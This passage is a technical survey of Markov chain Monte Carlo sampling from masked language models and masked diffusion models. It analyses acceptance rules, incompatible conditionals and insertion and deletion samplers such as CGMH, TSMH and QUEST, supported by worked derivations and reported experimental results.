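Wang and Cho (2019), in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, argued that BERT meets the condition. They defined a distribution over sentences of a fixed length. To score a sentence, they masked each position in turn and added up BERT's raw scores for the actual tokens. They made the sentence's probability proportional to the exponential of this sum, which is a product of one factor per position, so the distribution is a Markov random field. They then derived that a token's probability under this field, given all the other tokens,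 is BERT's ordinary prediction for that position when it is masked. This justified a sampler that starts from a row of masks, picks positions at random, fills each from BERT's prediction and never rejects a token.

BERT uses token i to score every other position, so changing that token changes all the scores in the sum. Wang and Cho's derivation mistakenly treats the other scores as constant. In a later blog post, *BERT has a Mouth and must Speak*, Cho took sole responsibility for the mistake and withdrew the claim that BERT is a Markov random field. He also conceded that there may be no joint distribution from which BERT's predictions can easily be derived. In June 2021 he added a note that Goyal and colleagues had fixed the problem by using BERT's predictions as proposals in Metropolis-Hastings.

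Goyal and colleagues give a two-token example of predictions that fit no joint distribution. Each token is a or b. The model predicts that the first token copies the second with probability 0.99, but it gives a and b probability 0.5 each for the second token, whatever the first token is. These conditionals are incompatible because if the first token depends on the second, the second must also depend on the first.

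With log-probabilities as the scores, Wang and Cho's random field for this model gives weight 0.99 × 0.5 to texts with equal tokens and 0.01 × 0.5 to texts with different tokens, so the tokens agree 99% of the time. Under the field, the second token matches the first with probability 0.99, although the model's prediction is 0.5 (own derivation).

Without an acceptance test, the two tokens agree with probability 0.99 after an update of the first token, whatever they were before, and with probability 0.5 after an update of the second. The share of texts with equal tokens therefore depends entirely on the update schedule (own derivation).

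| Update schedule | Tokens agree |
|---|---|
| Random position at each step | 74.5% |
| Alternating, text recorded after the first token's update | 99% |
| Alternating, text recorded after the second token's update | 50% |
| First token chosen 90% of the time | 94.1% |

Saving the text after each sweep gives 50% if the sweeps run from left to right and 99% if they run from right to left. If the conditionals were compatible, the direction would not matter, because each update would leave the same joint distribution μ unchanged.

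*Dependency Networks for Inference, Collaborative Filtering, and Data Visualization* (Heckerman, Chickering and colleagues, 2000) describes dependency networks, which consist of one conditional distribution per variable and may contain cycles, so two variables can each depend on the other. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) treats BERT as a dependency network. It cites Heckerman's proof that visiting the positions in a fixed order leads to a well-defined stationary distribution, and warns that different orders may lead to different distributions.

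For a trained BERT, whose conditionals are only approximately right, choosing positions uniformly is a convention. Yamakoshi and colleagues argue that choosing positions at random removes the ambiguity. They cite a theorem by Bengio and others that the random-order chain has a unique stationary distribution, which approaches the true distribution of the language if training recovers the true conditionals. But in the two-token example, choosing the first token 90% of the time also gives a unique stationary distribution, and it differs from the one that uniform choice gives. If the conditionals are the true ones, they are compatible, and every schedule that converges gives the same distribution (own derivation), so that case gives no reason to prefer uniform choice either.

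### How inconsistent real models are

The two-token example is extreme, so in practice it matters how far trained models' predictions are from fitting a single joint distribution. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) first explains why they can fail to fit one by counting free parameters. A joint distribution over L tokens from a vocabulary of V words has V^L − 1 free parameters, while a masked model's predictions of each token from all the others have L · (V^L − V^(L−1)). With two tokens and two words, the joint distribution has three and the masked model's predictions have four. A left-to-right model has exactly V^L − 1, so its next-token predictions always fit together, even before training.

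Having more numbers than necessary makes inconsistency possible but not inevitable. *CONTESTS* (2024), a framework for testing the consistency of language models, gives the example of a masked model estimated from counts of fixed-length word sequences. Its predictions agree with one another because they all come from one table of counts, which a neural network doesn't have.

To measure the inconsistency, Young and colleagues take two alternatives at each of two neighbouring positions, which gives four texts, such as "Brown cats", "Brown dogs", "White cats" and "White dogs". Eight predictions connect these texts, and they must satisfy one equation if they are compatible. The equation is Kolmogorov's criterion for the loop that changes the second word, changes the first, restores the second and restores the first (own derivation). In the two-token example, the product of the probabilities around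 this loop in one direction is 99², or 9,801, times the product in the other.

Young and colleagues solve the equation for one of the eight predictions and compare the result with the model's actual output. Over 7,431 sets of four texts, the average difference in log-probability was 0.836 for RoBERTa-base and 0.792 for RoBERTa-large, two successors of BERT. The ratio of the solved to the actual probability equals the ratio of the two products around the loop (own derivation), so a typical loop is off by a factor of about 2.2. This violation is serious, but much smaller than 9,801. The exact figure should be given little weight, because they generated the test texts automatically and call their procedure somewhat unprincipled.

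Larger models had the problem too. UL2-20B, which has 20 billion parameters, can answer a multiple-choice question under different masking patterns. For example, some words of the question can be masked as well and then supplied as given output. On the MMLU benchmark, two such patterns led to different answers 14% of the time on average. Inconsistency between masking patterns differs from inconsistency between single-gap predictions, but both show that the outputs do not come from one joint distribution.

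In *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023) fixed all but two positions in a sentence and ran BERT for every possible word in either position, which took more than 28,000 runs per sentence. They then used an algorithm to search for the joint distribution over the two words whose conditionals were closest to BERT's. If BERT's predictions were compatible, the remaining gap would be zero. For words that occurred in the text, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence was 0.04–0.10 for randomly chosen pairs and 0.13–0.18 for adjacent pairs, so the predictions were less compatible for adjacent words, which depend more on each other.

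Finding the closest joint distribution also gave better predictions. For adjacent pairs in one of the two datasets, with BERT-base, this method had a perplexity of 21.6 per word, compared with 74.7 when BERT treated the two masked words as independent, as it usually does. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text.) But the method is infeasible for whole sentences, so it cannot supply a target distribution for a text sampler.

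Yamakoshi and colleagues cite earlier work on dependency networks in which the deviations were negligible in practice. The RoBERTa measurements are direct evidence about masked language models, and they suggest that the deviations in these models are not negligible.

### Experiments with and without the test

Goyal and colleagues ran the comparison that Wang and Cho's error made necessary. Their 2021 results are for BERT and translation models of that period, so they show how the samplers differ but not what masked models can do now.

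They tried two targets. Both sum a score for each token, computed with that token masked. One uses BERT's raw scores, as Wang and Cho did, and the other uses log-probabilities. For each target, they compared a Metropolis-Hastings sampler that uses the full acceptance rule with the sampler that accepts every proposal. The results below are for German-to-English translation, with the log-probability target and unrestricted proposals.

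| | No acceptance test | Metropolis-Hastings |
|---|---|---|
| Energy (lower is more probable under the target) | 31.12 | 11.13 |
| Share of steps that changed the text | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| BLEU (overlap with reference translations) | 9.03 | 24.74 |

All chains started from the same text. Without the test, the translations kept getting worse as the chain ran, which suggests that the distribution it was approaching was itself poor. Comparing energies favors one of the two samplers, because only that one was built to draw from the target distribution, but BLEU does not depend on the target and shows the same large gap.

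The acceptance rates were about 0.9, but only 11–13% of steps changed the text, because most accepted proposals put back the token that was already there. A high acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of how fast such a chain moves.

Three people rated 120 freely generated sentences for coherence and fluency on a four-point scale. With BERT-large, sentences from the sampler without a test scored 1.15 on both measures, while those from Metropolis-Hastings with raw scores scored 2.0 for coherence and 2.25 for fluency. Wang and Cho had obtained a fluency of 2.37 for BERT-large without a test, also on a four-point scale but with different raters. Their sampler drew only from the 100 most probable words, whereas Goyal and colleagues kept the full vocabulary. Restricting the choice also narrowed the gap in translation between sampling with and without the test. When proposals were limited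 to the most likely tokens that together held 80% of the probability, BLEU was 23.55 without the test and 27.23 with it, but both chains moved to a new text in only 5–6% of steps.

Yamakoshi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion a year later. They drew 5,000 eleven-token sentences from BERT-base with each sampler and compared them with sentences from Wikipedia and BookCorpus, on which BERT was trained. Word frequency ranks correlated with those in the corpus at 0.75 for the sampler without an acceptance test and at 0.48 for Metropolis-Hastings. The frequencies of parts of speech and grammatical relations were also closer to the corpus without the test.

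The two findings do not conflict, because a correct acceptance rule makes the sampler reach the chosen target, which may itself be a poor model of language. Multiplying single-gap predictions distorts a distribution even when the predictions are compatible (own derivation). Suppose the true probabilities are 0.90 for aa, 0.08 for bb, and 0.01 each for ab and ba. Given one b, the other token is b with probability 0.08/0.09 = 0.89, so bb gets weight 0.89² = 0.79. The same calculation gives aa a weight of 0.98. After renormalization, aa has probability 0.55 and bb has 0.45. The true probability of bb is about one eleventh that of aa, but the product makes them nearly equal because each b is likely given the other, and the product does not account for how rare the pair is.

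Goyal and colleagues observed that rows of full stops are among the most probable texts under both of their targets, which fits this account because each full stop in such a row is easy to predict from the others. Torroba Hennigen and Kim's measurements also support it. In their two-word setting, the perplexity on adjacent pairs was 74.7 under independence, 126 under the product of BERT-base's probabilities, and 13,568 under its exponentiated raw scores. With BERT-large, the product of probabilities did better than independence on adjacent pairs, but the raw scores remained far worse. *Mix and Match* uses raw scores over the whole sentence as its fluency term.

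Differences in the experiments may also have contributed. Goyal and colleagues generated sentences of 15 to 45 tokens with 100 sweeps each, while Yamakoshi and colleagues discarded the first 1,000 sweeps and then kept one text in every 500. Before Yamakoshi and colleagues added occasional restarts from a row of masks, some of their chains still repeated the same sentence for 5,000 sweeps. A phrase such as "Papua New Guinea" almost never changes one word at a time. *Mix and Match* runs only 8 to 15 sweeps, so its output must still depend on the sentence it started from. Yamakoshi and colleagues' restarts bypass the acceptance test, so their Metropolis-Hastings chain also reaches its target only approximately (own derivation).

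### Leaving out only the token probabilities

Neither group tried a sampler that accepts or rejects proposals using the target ratio alone, ignoring the masked model's token probabilities, but its behaviour can be derived. While the rest of the text stays fixed, the masked model draws every proposal for position i from the same distribution. Repeated updates of that position would therefore converge to probabilities proportional to m(v|x₋ᵢ) · π(v|x₋ᵢ), the masked model's probability for token v times the target's. By the result of the previous section, if the masked model's predictions are compatible with a joint distribution μ, the chain samples from a distribution proportional to μ·π.

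When the predictions are incompatible, no such formula exists. The target ratios multiply to 1 around any loop, so an acceptance test that uses only these ratios cannot remove the factor by which the proposals violate Kolmogorov's criterion. In the two-token example, this factor is 9,801 for every target. If the target gives all four texts the same probability, the test accepts every proposal, and the tokens agree 74.5% of the time when positions are chosen at random. The full rule, which includes the proposal probabilities, gives the correct 50% (own derivation).

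A current sampler tests the same kind of ratio. Zalouk, Counathe and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Masked Diffusion Models to Self-Correct with Leave-One-Out Transformers*, built a network that predicts every token from all the others in a single run, without seeing the token it predicts. They use these predictions to revise generated text, and one of their revision rules, which they call Metropolis-Hastings, draws a replacement from m(·|x₋ᵢ) and accepts it with probability

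min(1, m(x'ᵢ|x₋ᵢ) / m(xᵢ|x₋ᵢ))

To sample from the model's own distribution, the correct rule is Gibbs sampling, which accepts every proposal. With the extra acceptance test, repeated updates at one position converge to probabilities proportional to m(v|x₋ᵢ)² instead of m(v|x₋ᵢ). For example, if the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the sampler chooses them with probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06. If the model's predictions are the conditional distributions of a joint distribution μ, and the sampler updates one position at a time, the chain samples from the distribution proportional to μ² (own derivation).

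Zalouk and colleagues use the test to avoid overwriting good tokens with worse ones, and sharpening the distribution serves that purpose. Karan and Du deliberately target such a power distribution. On the OpenWebText dataset, self-correction with the new network beat an earlier revision method, ReMDM, on a measure of similarity to human text and on the trade-off between quality and diversity, with an eighth of the model runs. A user who needs samples in the model's own proportions, for example to estimate how often it produces some kind of sentence, should leave the test out.

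### Changing several tokens at once

Zalouk and colleagues' network is a masked diffusion model, a type of model that generates text by starting from a row of masks and revealing tokens in stages. These models are closely related to BERT, and *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction* (2025) explains that their training loss also rewards correct predictions of masked tokens from the visible ones. Some now have up to 100 billion parameters. Revealing several tokens per step saves time, but each is drawn independently, so the tokens may not fit together. A standard masked diffusion model never revises a token it has revealed.

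Revising several tokens in parallel can also produce the wrong distribution, even when the predictions are compatible. One of Zalouk and colleagues' rules divides the positions into groups and redraws a whole group at once, each token from its prediction given the current text. Suppose two tokens in the same group should agree 99% of the time, and the model predicts each from the other with the correct probabilities. From the text ab, the new first token usually copies the old b and the new second token usually copies the old a, so the most likely result is ba. Each update keeps equal tokens equal, or different tokens different, with probability 0.99² + 0.01² ≈ 0.98. In the long run the tokens agree only half the time (own derivation), whereas updating them one after the other would give the correct 99%.

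An acceptance test with the right probabilities removes this error. In Goyal and colleagues' translation experiments, block proposals with such a test raised the share of steps that changed the text from about 0.12 to 0.41, with a BLEU score of about 27. Block updates without a test stayed at 9.03 BLEU. Goyal and colleagues started with large blocks and shrank them as the chain ran, because changing many tokens at once makes rejection more likely.

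*Query-Efficient Rejection Sampling for Parallel Masked Diffusion* (2026) applies a rejection test as the model unmasks tokens. The model draws a block of tokens independently, and the test corrects for the dependence between them. An earlier exact method needed one run of the model per token in the block, so drawing the tokens together saved no runs. The new method needs at most (1 + 2B) · e^(2B) runs per step on average, whatever the block size, where B is a limit at which the method clips a quantity in the test. This bound is about 5 runs for B = 0.5, 22 for B = 1 and 273 for B = 2 (own calculation), so at B = 1 the method is guaranteed to need fewer than one run per token only for blocks of more than 22 tokens.

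Other methods train a model to make or guide the corrections. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (2026) changes the noise process used in training, so that the model learns to replace wrong tokens as well as masks. According to that paper, *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction* adds a learned score for each token to an existing model. If a method's choice of which token to revise depends on the text, an exact acceptance rule also needs the position factor described earlier.

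*Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) derives a correction step that satisfies detailed balance without an acceptance test. From a partly masked text z, the model produces a guess y at the full text. A second prediction turns y into a clean text, which the procedure masks again to give the next z. If the second prediction follows the exact distribution of clean texts that could have led to y, moves between any two partly masked texts are equally frequent in both directions. A trained network only approximates that distribution, and its error affects the distribution the chain samples from.

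## Inserting and deleting words

To reach texts of different lengths, a sampler must insert and delete words as well as replace them. Insertions and deletions take more care to balance than replacements because an insertion involves two random choices, a slot and a word to put in it, while the deletion that undoes it involves only one, the word to remove.

### Pairing each insertion with a deletion

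Let c_ins and c_del be the chances that the sampler chooses to insert or to delete. To insert, it picks slot i with probability s(i|x) and then a word v with probability g(v|x,i), which gives the longer text x'. To undo this, it must choose a deletion and then pick position i in x', with probability d(i|x'). The acceptance ratio for the insertion is therefore

[π(x')/π(x)] · [c_del · d(i|x')] / [c_ins · s(i|x) · g(v|x,i)]

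and the ratio for the deletion is the same fraction upside down.

In a made-up example (own derivation), the sampler proposes to change "She drank tea" to "She drank green tea". The target gives the longer sentence 0.02 times the probability of the shorter one. The sampler proposes insertions and deletions equally often. To insert "green", it picks the right slot out of four with probability 1/4 and draws the word with probability 0.05. To reverse the move, it picks "green" out of four words with probability 1/4. The factors of 1/4 cancel, so the acceptance ratio is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. If the sampler used only the target ratio, it would accept with probability 0.02. The longer sentence has a low probability mainly because "hot", "some", "herbal" and thousands of other words could also fill the slot, and dividing by the probability of drawing "green" accounts for that.

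Statisticians met this problem in models with an unknown number of parameters, and Green's reversible-jump method of 1995 is the standard solution. It pairs every move that adds parameters with one that removes them, and puts the probabilities of both into the acceptance ratio. If the parameters are continuous, the ratio also needs a Jacobian, which measures how much the move stretches or squeezes the space. The *Tutorial* for Gen, a programming system for probabilistic models, fits a function made of an unknown number of flat segments, each covering a share of an interval. Suppose a move splits a segment with share 0.5 by drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1, so that the new shares are 0.5u and 0.5(1 − u). The range of u has length 1, but the range of each new share has length 0.5, so the share's density is twice as high. The Jacobian, here 0.5, corrects for this (own derivation).

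Words are discrete, so each combination of a text, a slot and a word has a probability rather than a density. An insertion turns this combination into a longer text with a marked position, and the matching deletion recovers exactly the same text, slot and word. Green's method therefore needs no Jacobian for text, only an accounting of the probabilities of each move and its reverse.

### CGMH's three acceptance formulas

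Miao and colleagues published the best-known sampler of this kind, CGMH. At each step it selects a random word of the current sentence and one of its three equally likely edits. For a replacement it draws the new word from the target's own conditional distribution, so the probability of each candidate is proportional to π of the whole sentence that contains it. For an insertion it first puts a placeholder into the sentence and then fills it in the same way. Before taking the minimum with 1, the acceptance ratios are

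- replacement: 1
- insertion: c_del · π(x') / (c_ins · g(x'|x) · π(x))
- deletion: c_ins · g(x|x') · π(x') / (c_del · π(x))

where g is the probability of the inserted word. The replacement ratio is 1 because this step is Gibbs sampling, at least if the sampler considers the whole vocabulary. (CGMH considers only a shortlist of candidate words, which a later section takes up.)

The insertion formula simplifies further. Let S be the sum of π over all the sentences that one can make by putting some word into the chosen slot. Then g(x'|x) = π(x')/S, and with equal chances of inserting and deleting the ratio becomes

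π(x') / (g(x'|x) · π(x)) = S / π(x)

The formula no longer depends on the new word (own derivation). In the tea example, S/π(x) is 0.4 whether the word is "green", "herbal" or anything else. If "herbal" is five times rarer than "green" under the target, the sampler also draws it a fifth as often, and the two differences cancel. The program could therefore decide whether to insert a word in the slot before drawing the word.

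For a deletion, the ratio is π(x')/S, where S is now the sum of π over the sentences formed by putting each possible word in the deleted word's position. The ratio for deleting "green" is 1/0.4 = 2.5, so the sampler always accepts the deletion. Deleting "drank" leaves "She green tea", which is far less probable than the original sentence. Since S is at least as large as π of the original sentence, the sampler almost always rejects this deletion.

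Miao and colleagues report that, on their paraphrasing task, the sampler variant without a term for similarity to the original sentence accepted 100% of replacements, 9.2% of insertions and 5.1% of deletions. The formula guarantees the 100% rate, so that rate is not evidence of good proposals. The other two rates fit the description above, since most positions in a finished sentence don't need another word and most of its words are necessary. If each kind of edit makes up a third of the proposals, about one step in 21 changes the sentence's length (own calculation).

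The chains accepted 9.2% of proposed insertions and 5.1% of proposed deletions. Once a chain has settled, its average length stays constant, so it must accept as many insertions as deletions. If it proposes both equally often, the two rates should be equal (own derivation). Either the sentences were still growing, by roughly 0.7 words in 50 steps, or insertions and deletions were not proposed equally often. Growth is plausible because the chains were short and started from the sentence to be paraphrased. But Miao and colleagues report an overall acceptance rate of 32.9%, while the plain average of the rates for replacement, insertion and deletion is 38.1%. The overall rate would fit if replacements made up about 28% of the proposals instead of a third (own calculation), so the proportions may have been uneven as well.

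### The position probability

None of the three formulas contains the probability of the position. Whether that matters depends on how the program draws it.

Suppose first that it draws uniformly from the words present, as the description of CGMH suggests. From a sentence with n words it selects any given position with probability 1/n. The longer sentence has n + 1 words, so the matching deletion selects its position with probability 1/(n + 1). The insertion ratio should therefore contain the factor n/(n + 1), and the deletion ratio its inverse. Without them, every acceptance ratio is too large by the factor |x'|/|x|, which is above 1 for insertions and below 1 for deletions. An error of this form, a function of the new text divided by the same function of the old one, moves the chain to a distribution that an earlier section derived. Here the chain samples from

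|x| · π(x)

provided that it makes only moves it can also undo (own derivation). Replacements don't disturb this result because they leave the length alone.

For a 20-word sentence, the error in a single insertion is only 5%, but the errors multiply. Going from 10 words to 20, their product is 11/10 · 12/11 · … · 20/19 = 2, so 20-word sentences appear twice as often, relative to 10-word ones, as they should. The chain's average sentence length exceeds the target's by the variance of the target's lengths divided by their mean. If the target's lengths have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, the chain's sentences average 25 words (own derivation).

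Omitting the other parts of the proposal probability causes much larger errors. The table assumes a simpler sampler that draws every inserted or replacement word according to fixed word frequencies (own derivation).

| Factor left out | The target is multiplied by | 20 words relative to 10 words |
|---|---|---|
| Position, drawn from the words present | length | 2 times too frequent |
| Kind of edit, with insertions proposed twice as often as deletions | 2 to the power of the length | 1,024 times too frequent |
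| New word, with a frequency of 1/1,000 for each | 1/1,000 to the power of the length | 10³⁰ times too rare |

In the second row, the chain may not settle on a distribution. If the target's probability for each length falls by less than half with each added word, the multiplied weights sum to infinity and the sentences keep growing.

### Whether the last slot is reachable

A sentence with n words has n + 1 slots for a new word. A program that selects a word and inserts in front of it can never use the last slot, so if it deletes the last word, no insertion can undo that move. An exact rule must reject such a deletion because the probability of the reverse proposal is zero. CGMH's deletion formula assumes that the matching insertion exists, so it does not reject the deletion.

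A small example shows how accepting or rejecting deletions of the last word can change the distribution (own derivation). Suppose texts have one or two words, all words are interchangeable, and the target gives each length a probability of 1/2. If the program rejects these deletions, two-word texts make up 2/3 of the samples in the long run, consistent with the formula |x|·π(x). If it accepts them, the share is the correct 1/2, because the unmatched deletions exactly offset the missing position factor's bias toward longer texts.

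That cancellation relies on the words being interchangeable. In English, the last token of a sentence is usually a full stop, and a sampler using a language model trained on complete sentences will rarely delete it. If the sampler inserts before the selected token, it will therefore seldom make an unmatched deletion, and it should come close to |x|·π(x), with the full stop counted in |x|. If it inserts after the selected token, it cannot insert at the beginning of the sentence. Opening words such as "but" are easy to drop, so unmatched deletions would be common and no simple formula gives the resulting distribution. Miao and colleagues write that the placeholder goes in at the current position, which suggests that they insert before the selected token but does not settle the question. The procedure as they describe it therefore probably favours 20-word sentences over 10-word ones by a factor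 of two, relative to π, but this has not been established for their program.

The chain can still reach every sentence despite the unreachable slot. To add a word at the end, the sampler can insert a copy of the last word in front of it and then replace the last word. Miao and colleagues describe a route between any two sentences that deletes all the old words before inserting the new ones. Under a hard constraint such as required keywords, this route passes through sentences of probability zero. Inserting the new words before deleting the old ones avoids the problem (own derivation).

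### Drawing from slots

The simplest repair keeps the acceptance formulas and changes how the program draws positions. Su Jianlin (苏剑林, 2021) explains CGMH and reimplements it this way in *【Search-based Text】 (4) Constructing Sentences through Addition, Deletion, and Modification*. To insert into a sentence of n words, his procedure picks one of n + 1 slots, including the one at the end. To delete from the resulting sentence, it picks one of n + 1 words. Every deletion now has a matching insertion. Both position probabilities are 1/(n + 1), so they cancel, and the formulas, which were off by a factor of n/(n + 1), become exact.

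Keywords can bring the problem back. Su suggests recording where the keywords are and making sure that the program never selects them for replacement or deletion. There are two ways to do this. If the program picks from all the words and skips the step when it hits a keyword, the probabilities still cancel. If it picks only from the other words, a sentence of n + 1 words with k keywords offers n + 1 − k choices, and the insertion ratio lacks a factor of (n + 1)/(n + 1 − k). Multiplying these factors up from the bare keywords shows that the chain samples from

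π(x) / C(|x|, k)

where C(|x|, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of |x| (own derivation). With two keywords that number is 45 for a 10-word sentence and 190 for a 20-word one, so the longer sentence is now about four times too rare. Protecting the keywords also fixes their order for good, as no sequence of permitted edits can move one past another.

Su also finds that a language model's probability favors very short sentences, and proposes raising it to a power γ slightly below 1. Unlike a missing factor, this changes the target openly, but the change can be larger than intended. Suppose a model ends the text with probability 0.05 at each step and otherwise picks one of 50 equally likely words. The average text has 19 words. With γ = 0.99, the average is about 85. With γ = 0.95, the total weight of all texts of a given length grows by 16% with each added word, so the weights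 sum to infinity and the chain has no distribution to converge to (own derivation). Su's demonstrations start from a few keywords and run for 128 steps, far too few for this to show.

### Several edits that give the same text

The sampler can turn "a very very old house" into "a very old house" by deleting either "very", and it can reverse the change by inserting a second "very" before or after the remaining one.

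The acceptance rule may use the probability of the one edit it records or add up the probabilities of both edits, as explained earlier, provided it does the same in both directions. Suppose S/π(x) is 0.3 for the slot before "very" and 0.6 for the slot after it. A program that records the slot accepts with probability 0.3 or 0.6, depending on the slot it drew. A program that adds up the probabilities of both insertions and both deletions gets a ratio of 0.4. In this case the two programs make the move equally often (own derivation).

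A programmer might mistakenly compare one insertion with two deletions, by writing a function that counts both ways of getting from the long text to the short one and comparing its result with the single insertion the program made. This doubles the insertion ratio. For a run of r equal words, the extra factors multiply to 1 · 2 · … · r, so a doubled word becomes twice as frequent as it should be and a tripled word six times as frequent (own derivation). Samplers do produce such repeats. *Language Generation via Combinatorial Constraint Satisfaction* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) lists "please be so very very careful." among the outputs of its own sampler, and CGMH also doubled the word when given the same keyword.

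Zhang and colleagues' sampler, TSMH, changes several words in one step, which quickly increases the number of routes between two texts. They motivate it with the example of turning "Paris is located in France" into a question, where one-word edits must pass through ungrammatical sentences. They computed an acceptance ratio of 5.93 × 10⁻¹² for deleting "is", so a chain would accept that deletion about once in 1.7 × 10¹¹ proposals.

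A TSMH proposal has these stages.

1. Pick k positions at random (three in the experiments).
2. List every combination of replacing, inserting, deleting or doing nothing at these positions. For a new word, specify only a category, such as question word or auxiliary verb. With three categories there are 8 options per position and 512 combinations, which Zhang and colleagues call templates.
3. Group the templates by how many hard constraints they violate, and pick a group. Each additional violation multiplies a group's chance by a very small number, such as 10⁻¹⁰.
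4. Fill in every template in the group with words drawn from a language model.
5. Pick one of the resulting sentences, with probability proportional to its language-model score times its score on any soft constraints.

Zhang and colleagues state the full acceptance rule, including the probability of the reverse proposal. For the forward proposal, they multiply the probabilities of the positions, the group, the words and the final pick, but they give no procedure for the reverse one. The same formula can't be applied directly in reverse, because the chance of picking x' in the last stage depends on the sentences that the program happened to draw for all the other templates. The reverse proposal would need its own set of alternative sentences, which the program has never drawn.

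An exact test is possible (own derivation). The program would run the search again from x', put the old sentence x into the template where it belongs, and draw new words for the other templates in that group. The test could then use the probability of picking x from among these sentences. Moves between x and x' balance when averaged over the competing sentences in both directions. The second search would roughly double the computation per step, and Zhang and colleagues describe no similar procedure.

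Their worked example doesn't use the reverse probability either. It changes the sentence about Paris to "Is Paris located in France?" and gives an acceptance ratio of 100%, because the two sentences have about the same probability under the target. But the constraint is that the sentence begins with a question word, which "Is" is not. Putting a question word in the same slot without changing the rest would satisfy the constraint, so whenever the example's template is available, a better group is available too. With a penalty of 10⁻¹⁰ per violation, TSMH would therefore almost never propose the move in the example, even though it would be certain to be accepted (own derivation).

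If the program tested proposals on the target ratio alone, it would count the language model and the soft constraints twice, once in the last stage of the proposal and again in the test. The error from omitting the position probability would also be larger than in CGMH. The program picks a given set of three positions with probability 1/C(|x|, 3), so omitting only this factor would make a 20-word sentence 9.5 times too frequent relative to a 10-word one, compared with 2 times for the one-word sampler (own derivation).

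Zhang and colleagues measured higher acceptance rates for TSMH than for CGMH, 24.5% against 5.5% for questions and 15.7% against 5.5% for commands, and took this as a sign that TSMH mixes faster. Larger steps between well-formed sentences may well speed up mixing. But an uncorrected chain can also accept more often than a correct one, so the rates can't establish faster mixing unless the acceptance test included the reverse probability. The 5.5% for CGMH is also unexpectedly low. A sampler that proposes replacements in a third of its steps and accepts all of them must accept at least a third of its proposals, so Zhang and colleagues must have run a different version or counted differently. One possible reason is their fluency score, a product of BERT's predictions for each masked word. BERT's prediction for a single gap is not the conditional distribution of that product, as the case of Wang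 and Cho showed, so replacements drawn from BERT would no longer be Gibbs steps, which are always accepted.

### Choosing the best sentence instead of sampling

The task results provide little evidence about any of these errors, because the programs do not output ordinary samples. To write sentences with given keywords, CGMH starts from the keywords alone, runs for at most 200 steps, and outputs the sentence with the lowest perplexity found after the first 100. Its sentences beat those of grid beam search, a method that builds sentences from left to right while keeping track of the keywords. With four keywords, volunteers rated the fluency of CGMH's sentences at 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.55 for grid beam search. This is good evidence that the chain finds fluent sentences, but a chain that visited the same sentences in the wrong proportions could have produced the same output.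 Perplexity is also an average per word, so picking the sentence with the lowest perplexity hides much of any bias towards longer texts.

In the paraphrasing task, Miao and colleagues keep the first sentence that differs enough from the original. TSMH runs for 100 steps and outputs the sentence with the highest π. When it generated questions with keywords, 92.7% satisfied all constraints, compared with 18.3% for CGMH with 300 one-word steps. An exact acceptance rule has no special advantage for this purpose, because the aim is to find one good sentence quickly and the result doesn't depend on long-run frequencies.

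Error correction comes closest to sampling, because CGMH outputs the sentence it has reached at step 100. But for this task Miao and colleagues also reject proposals whose likelihood becomes too small. If the minimum likelihood is fixed, the chain samples from the target restricted to sentences above that minimum. If it depends on the current sentence, the sampler rejects some moves to less likely sentences while still accepting the reverse moves, so probable sentences appear more often than they would under the target (own derivation). This helps when correcting a learner's grammar, because the most probable nearby sentence is usually the one wanted.

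## Rewriting the end of a text from a chosen position

Suffix resampling changes a text in larger steps than one-word edits do. It discards everything after some position and uses a language model to generate a new ending. With the right target distribution, most of the proposal ratio cancels, leaving only a ratio of lengths.

Faria, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *QUEST*, use this proposal to draw varied, high-quality translations. One step runs as follows.

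1. Pick a position i uniformly from the |x| positions of the current translation.
2. Keep the tokens before position i and let the translation model write the rest.
3. Score the new translation with an automatic quality metric, which serves as the reward r.
4. Accept or reject the new translation.

In a test with 25,000 proposals for one example sentence, replacing a single token almost always lowered the reward, while about half of the new endings raised it.

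### The acceptance rule of QUEST and QAlign

Write u for the tokens before the cut, e for the old ending and e' for the new one. If the target is the reward-tilted distribution, p(x) · exp(r(x)/β), the probability of the shared beginning cancels and the target ratio is

π(x')/π(x) = exp((r(x') − r(x))/β) · p(e'|u) / p(e|u)

The sampler proposes the new ending with probability (1/|x|) · p(e'|u). To return, it would have to pick the same position in x' and write the old ending, which has probability (1/|x'|) · p(e|u). The proposal ratio is therefore

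[|x| / |x'|] · p(e|u) / p(e'|u)

Multiplying the two lines removes the language model completely:

a(x'|x) = min(1, exp((r(x') − r(x))/β) · |x| / |x'|)

If the new ending begins with the same tokens as the old one, a later cut could also have produced the new text. This doesn't change the acceptance ratio, because the ratio is the same for every possible cut and therefore also when the proposal probabilities are summed over the cuts (own derivation).

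Faria and Smith use this rule in QAlign, their sampler for reward-tilted distributions. They point out that the rule needs no token probabilities, so it works with a commercial model that only continues a given text. If the interface applies its own temperature, the cancellation still holds, but the temperature-adjusted model replaces p in the target (own derivation).

QUEST and QAlign both include the length ratio in their published rules. QUEST uses a general form, the probability of drawing position i from the new text x' divided by the probability of drawing it from the old text x. With uniform cuts, this equals |x|/|x'|. QAlign included the explicit ratio from its first version in April 2025, and a blog post on Faria and Smith's method repeated it in October 2025.

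The main experiments with QUEST use a different target, proportional to exp(r(x)/β) alone. The language model then appears only in the proposal, so the factor p(e|u)/p(e'|u) does not cancel from the acceptance ratio. A program that left this factor out would sample from p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) instead. Faria and colleagues compared the two targets and found similar translation quality, with slightly more diverse translations from the target without the language model.

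In theory, though, that target has a serious defect (own derivation). Faria and colleagues clamp the metric's scores, so every text has at least a fixed minimum weight. Since there are infinitely many texts, the weights sum to infinity unless something limits the length. Even with a limit, gibberish can dominate. With β = 0.1, a vocabulary of 50,000 and rewards clamped between −4.6 and 4.6 (the range in one of their smaller tests), all nine-token texts together outweigh a single perfect translation, even if each has the lowest possible reward. A chain of 128 steps, the length they used, is very unlikely to reach this gibberish, because the translation model almost never proposes it. The good results therefore depend on stopping long before convergence. Including p in the target removes the defect.

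### What happens without the length ratio

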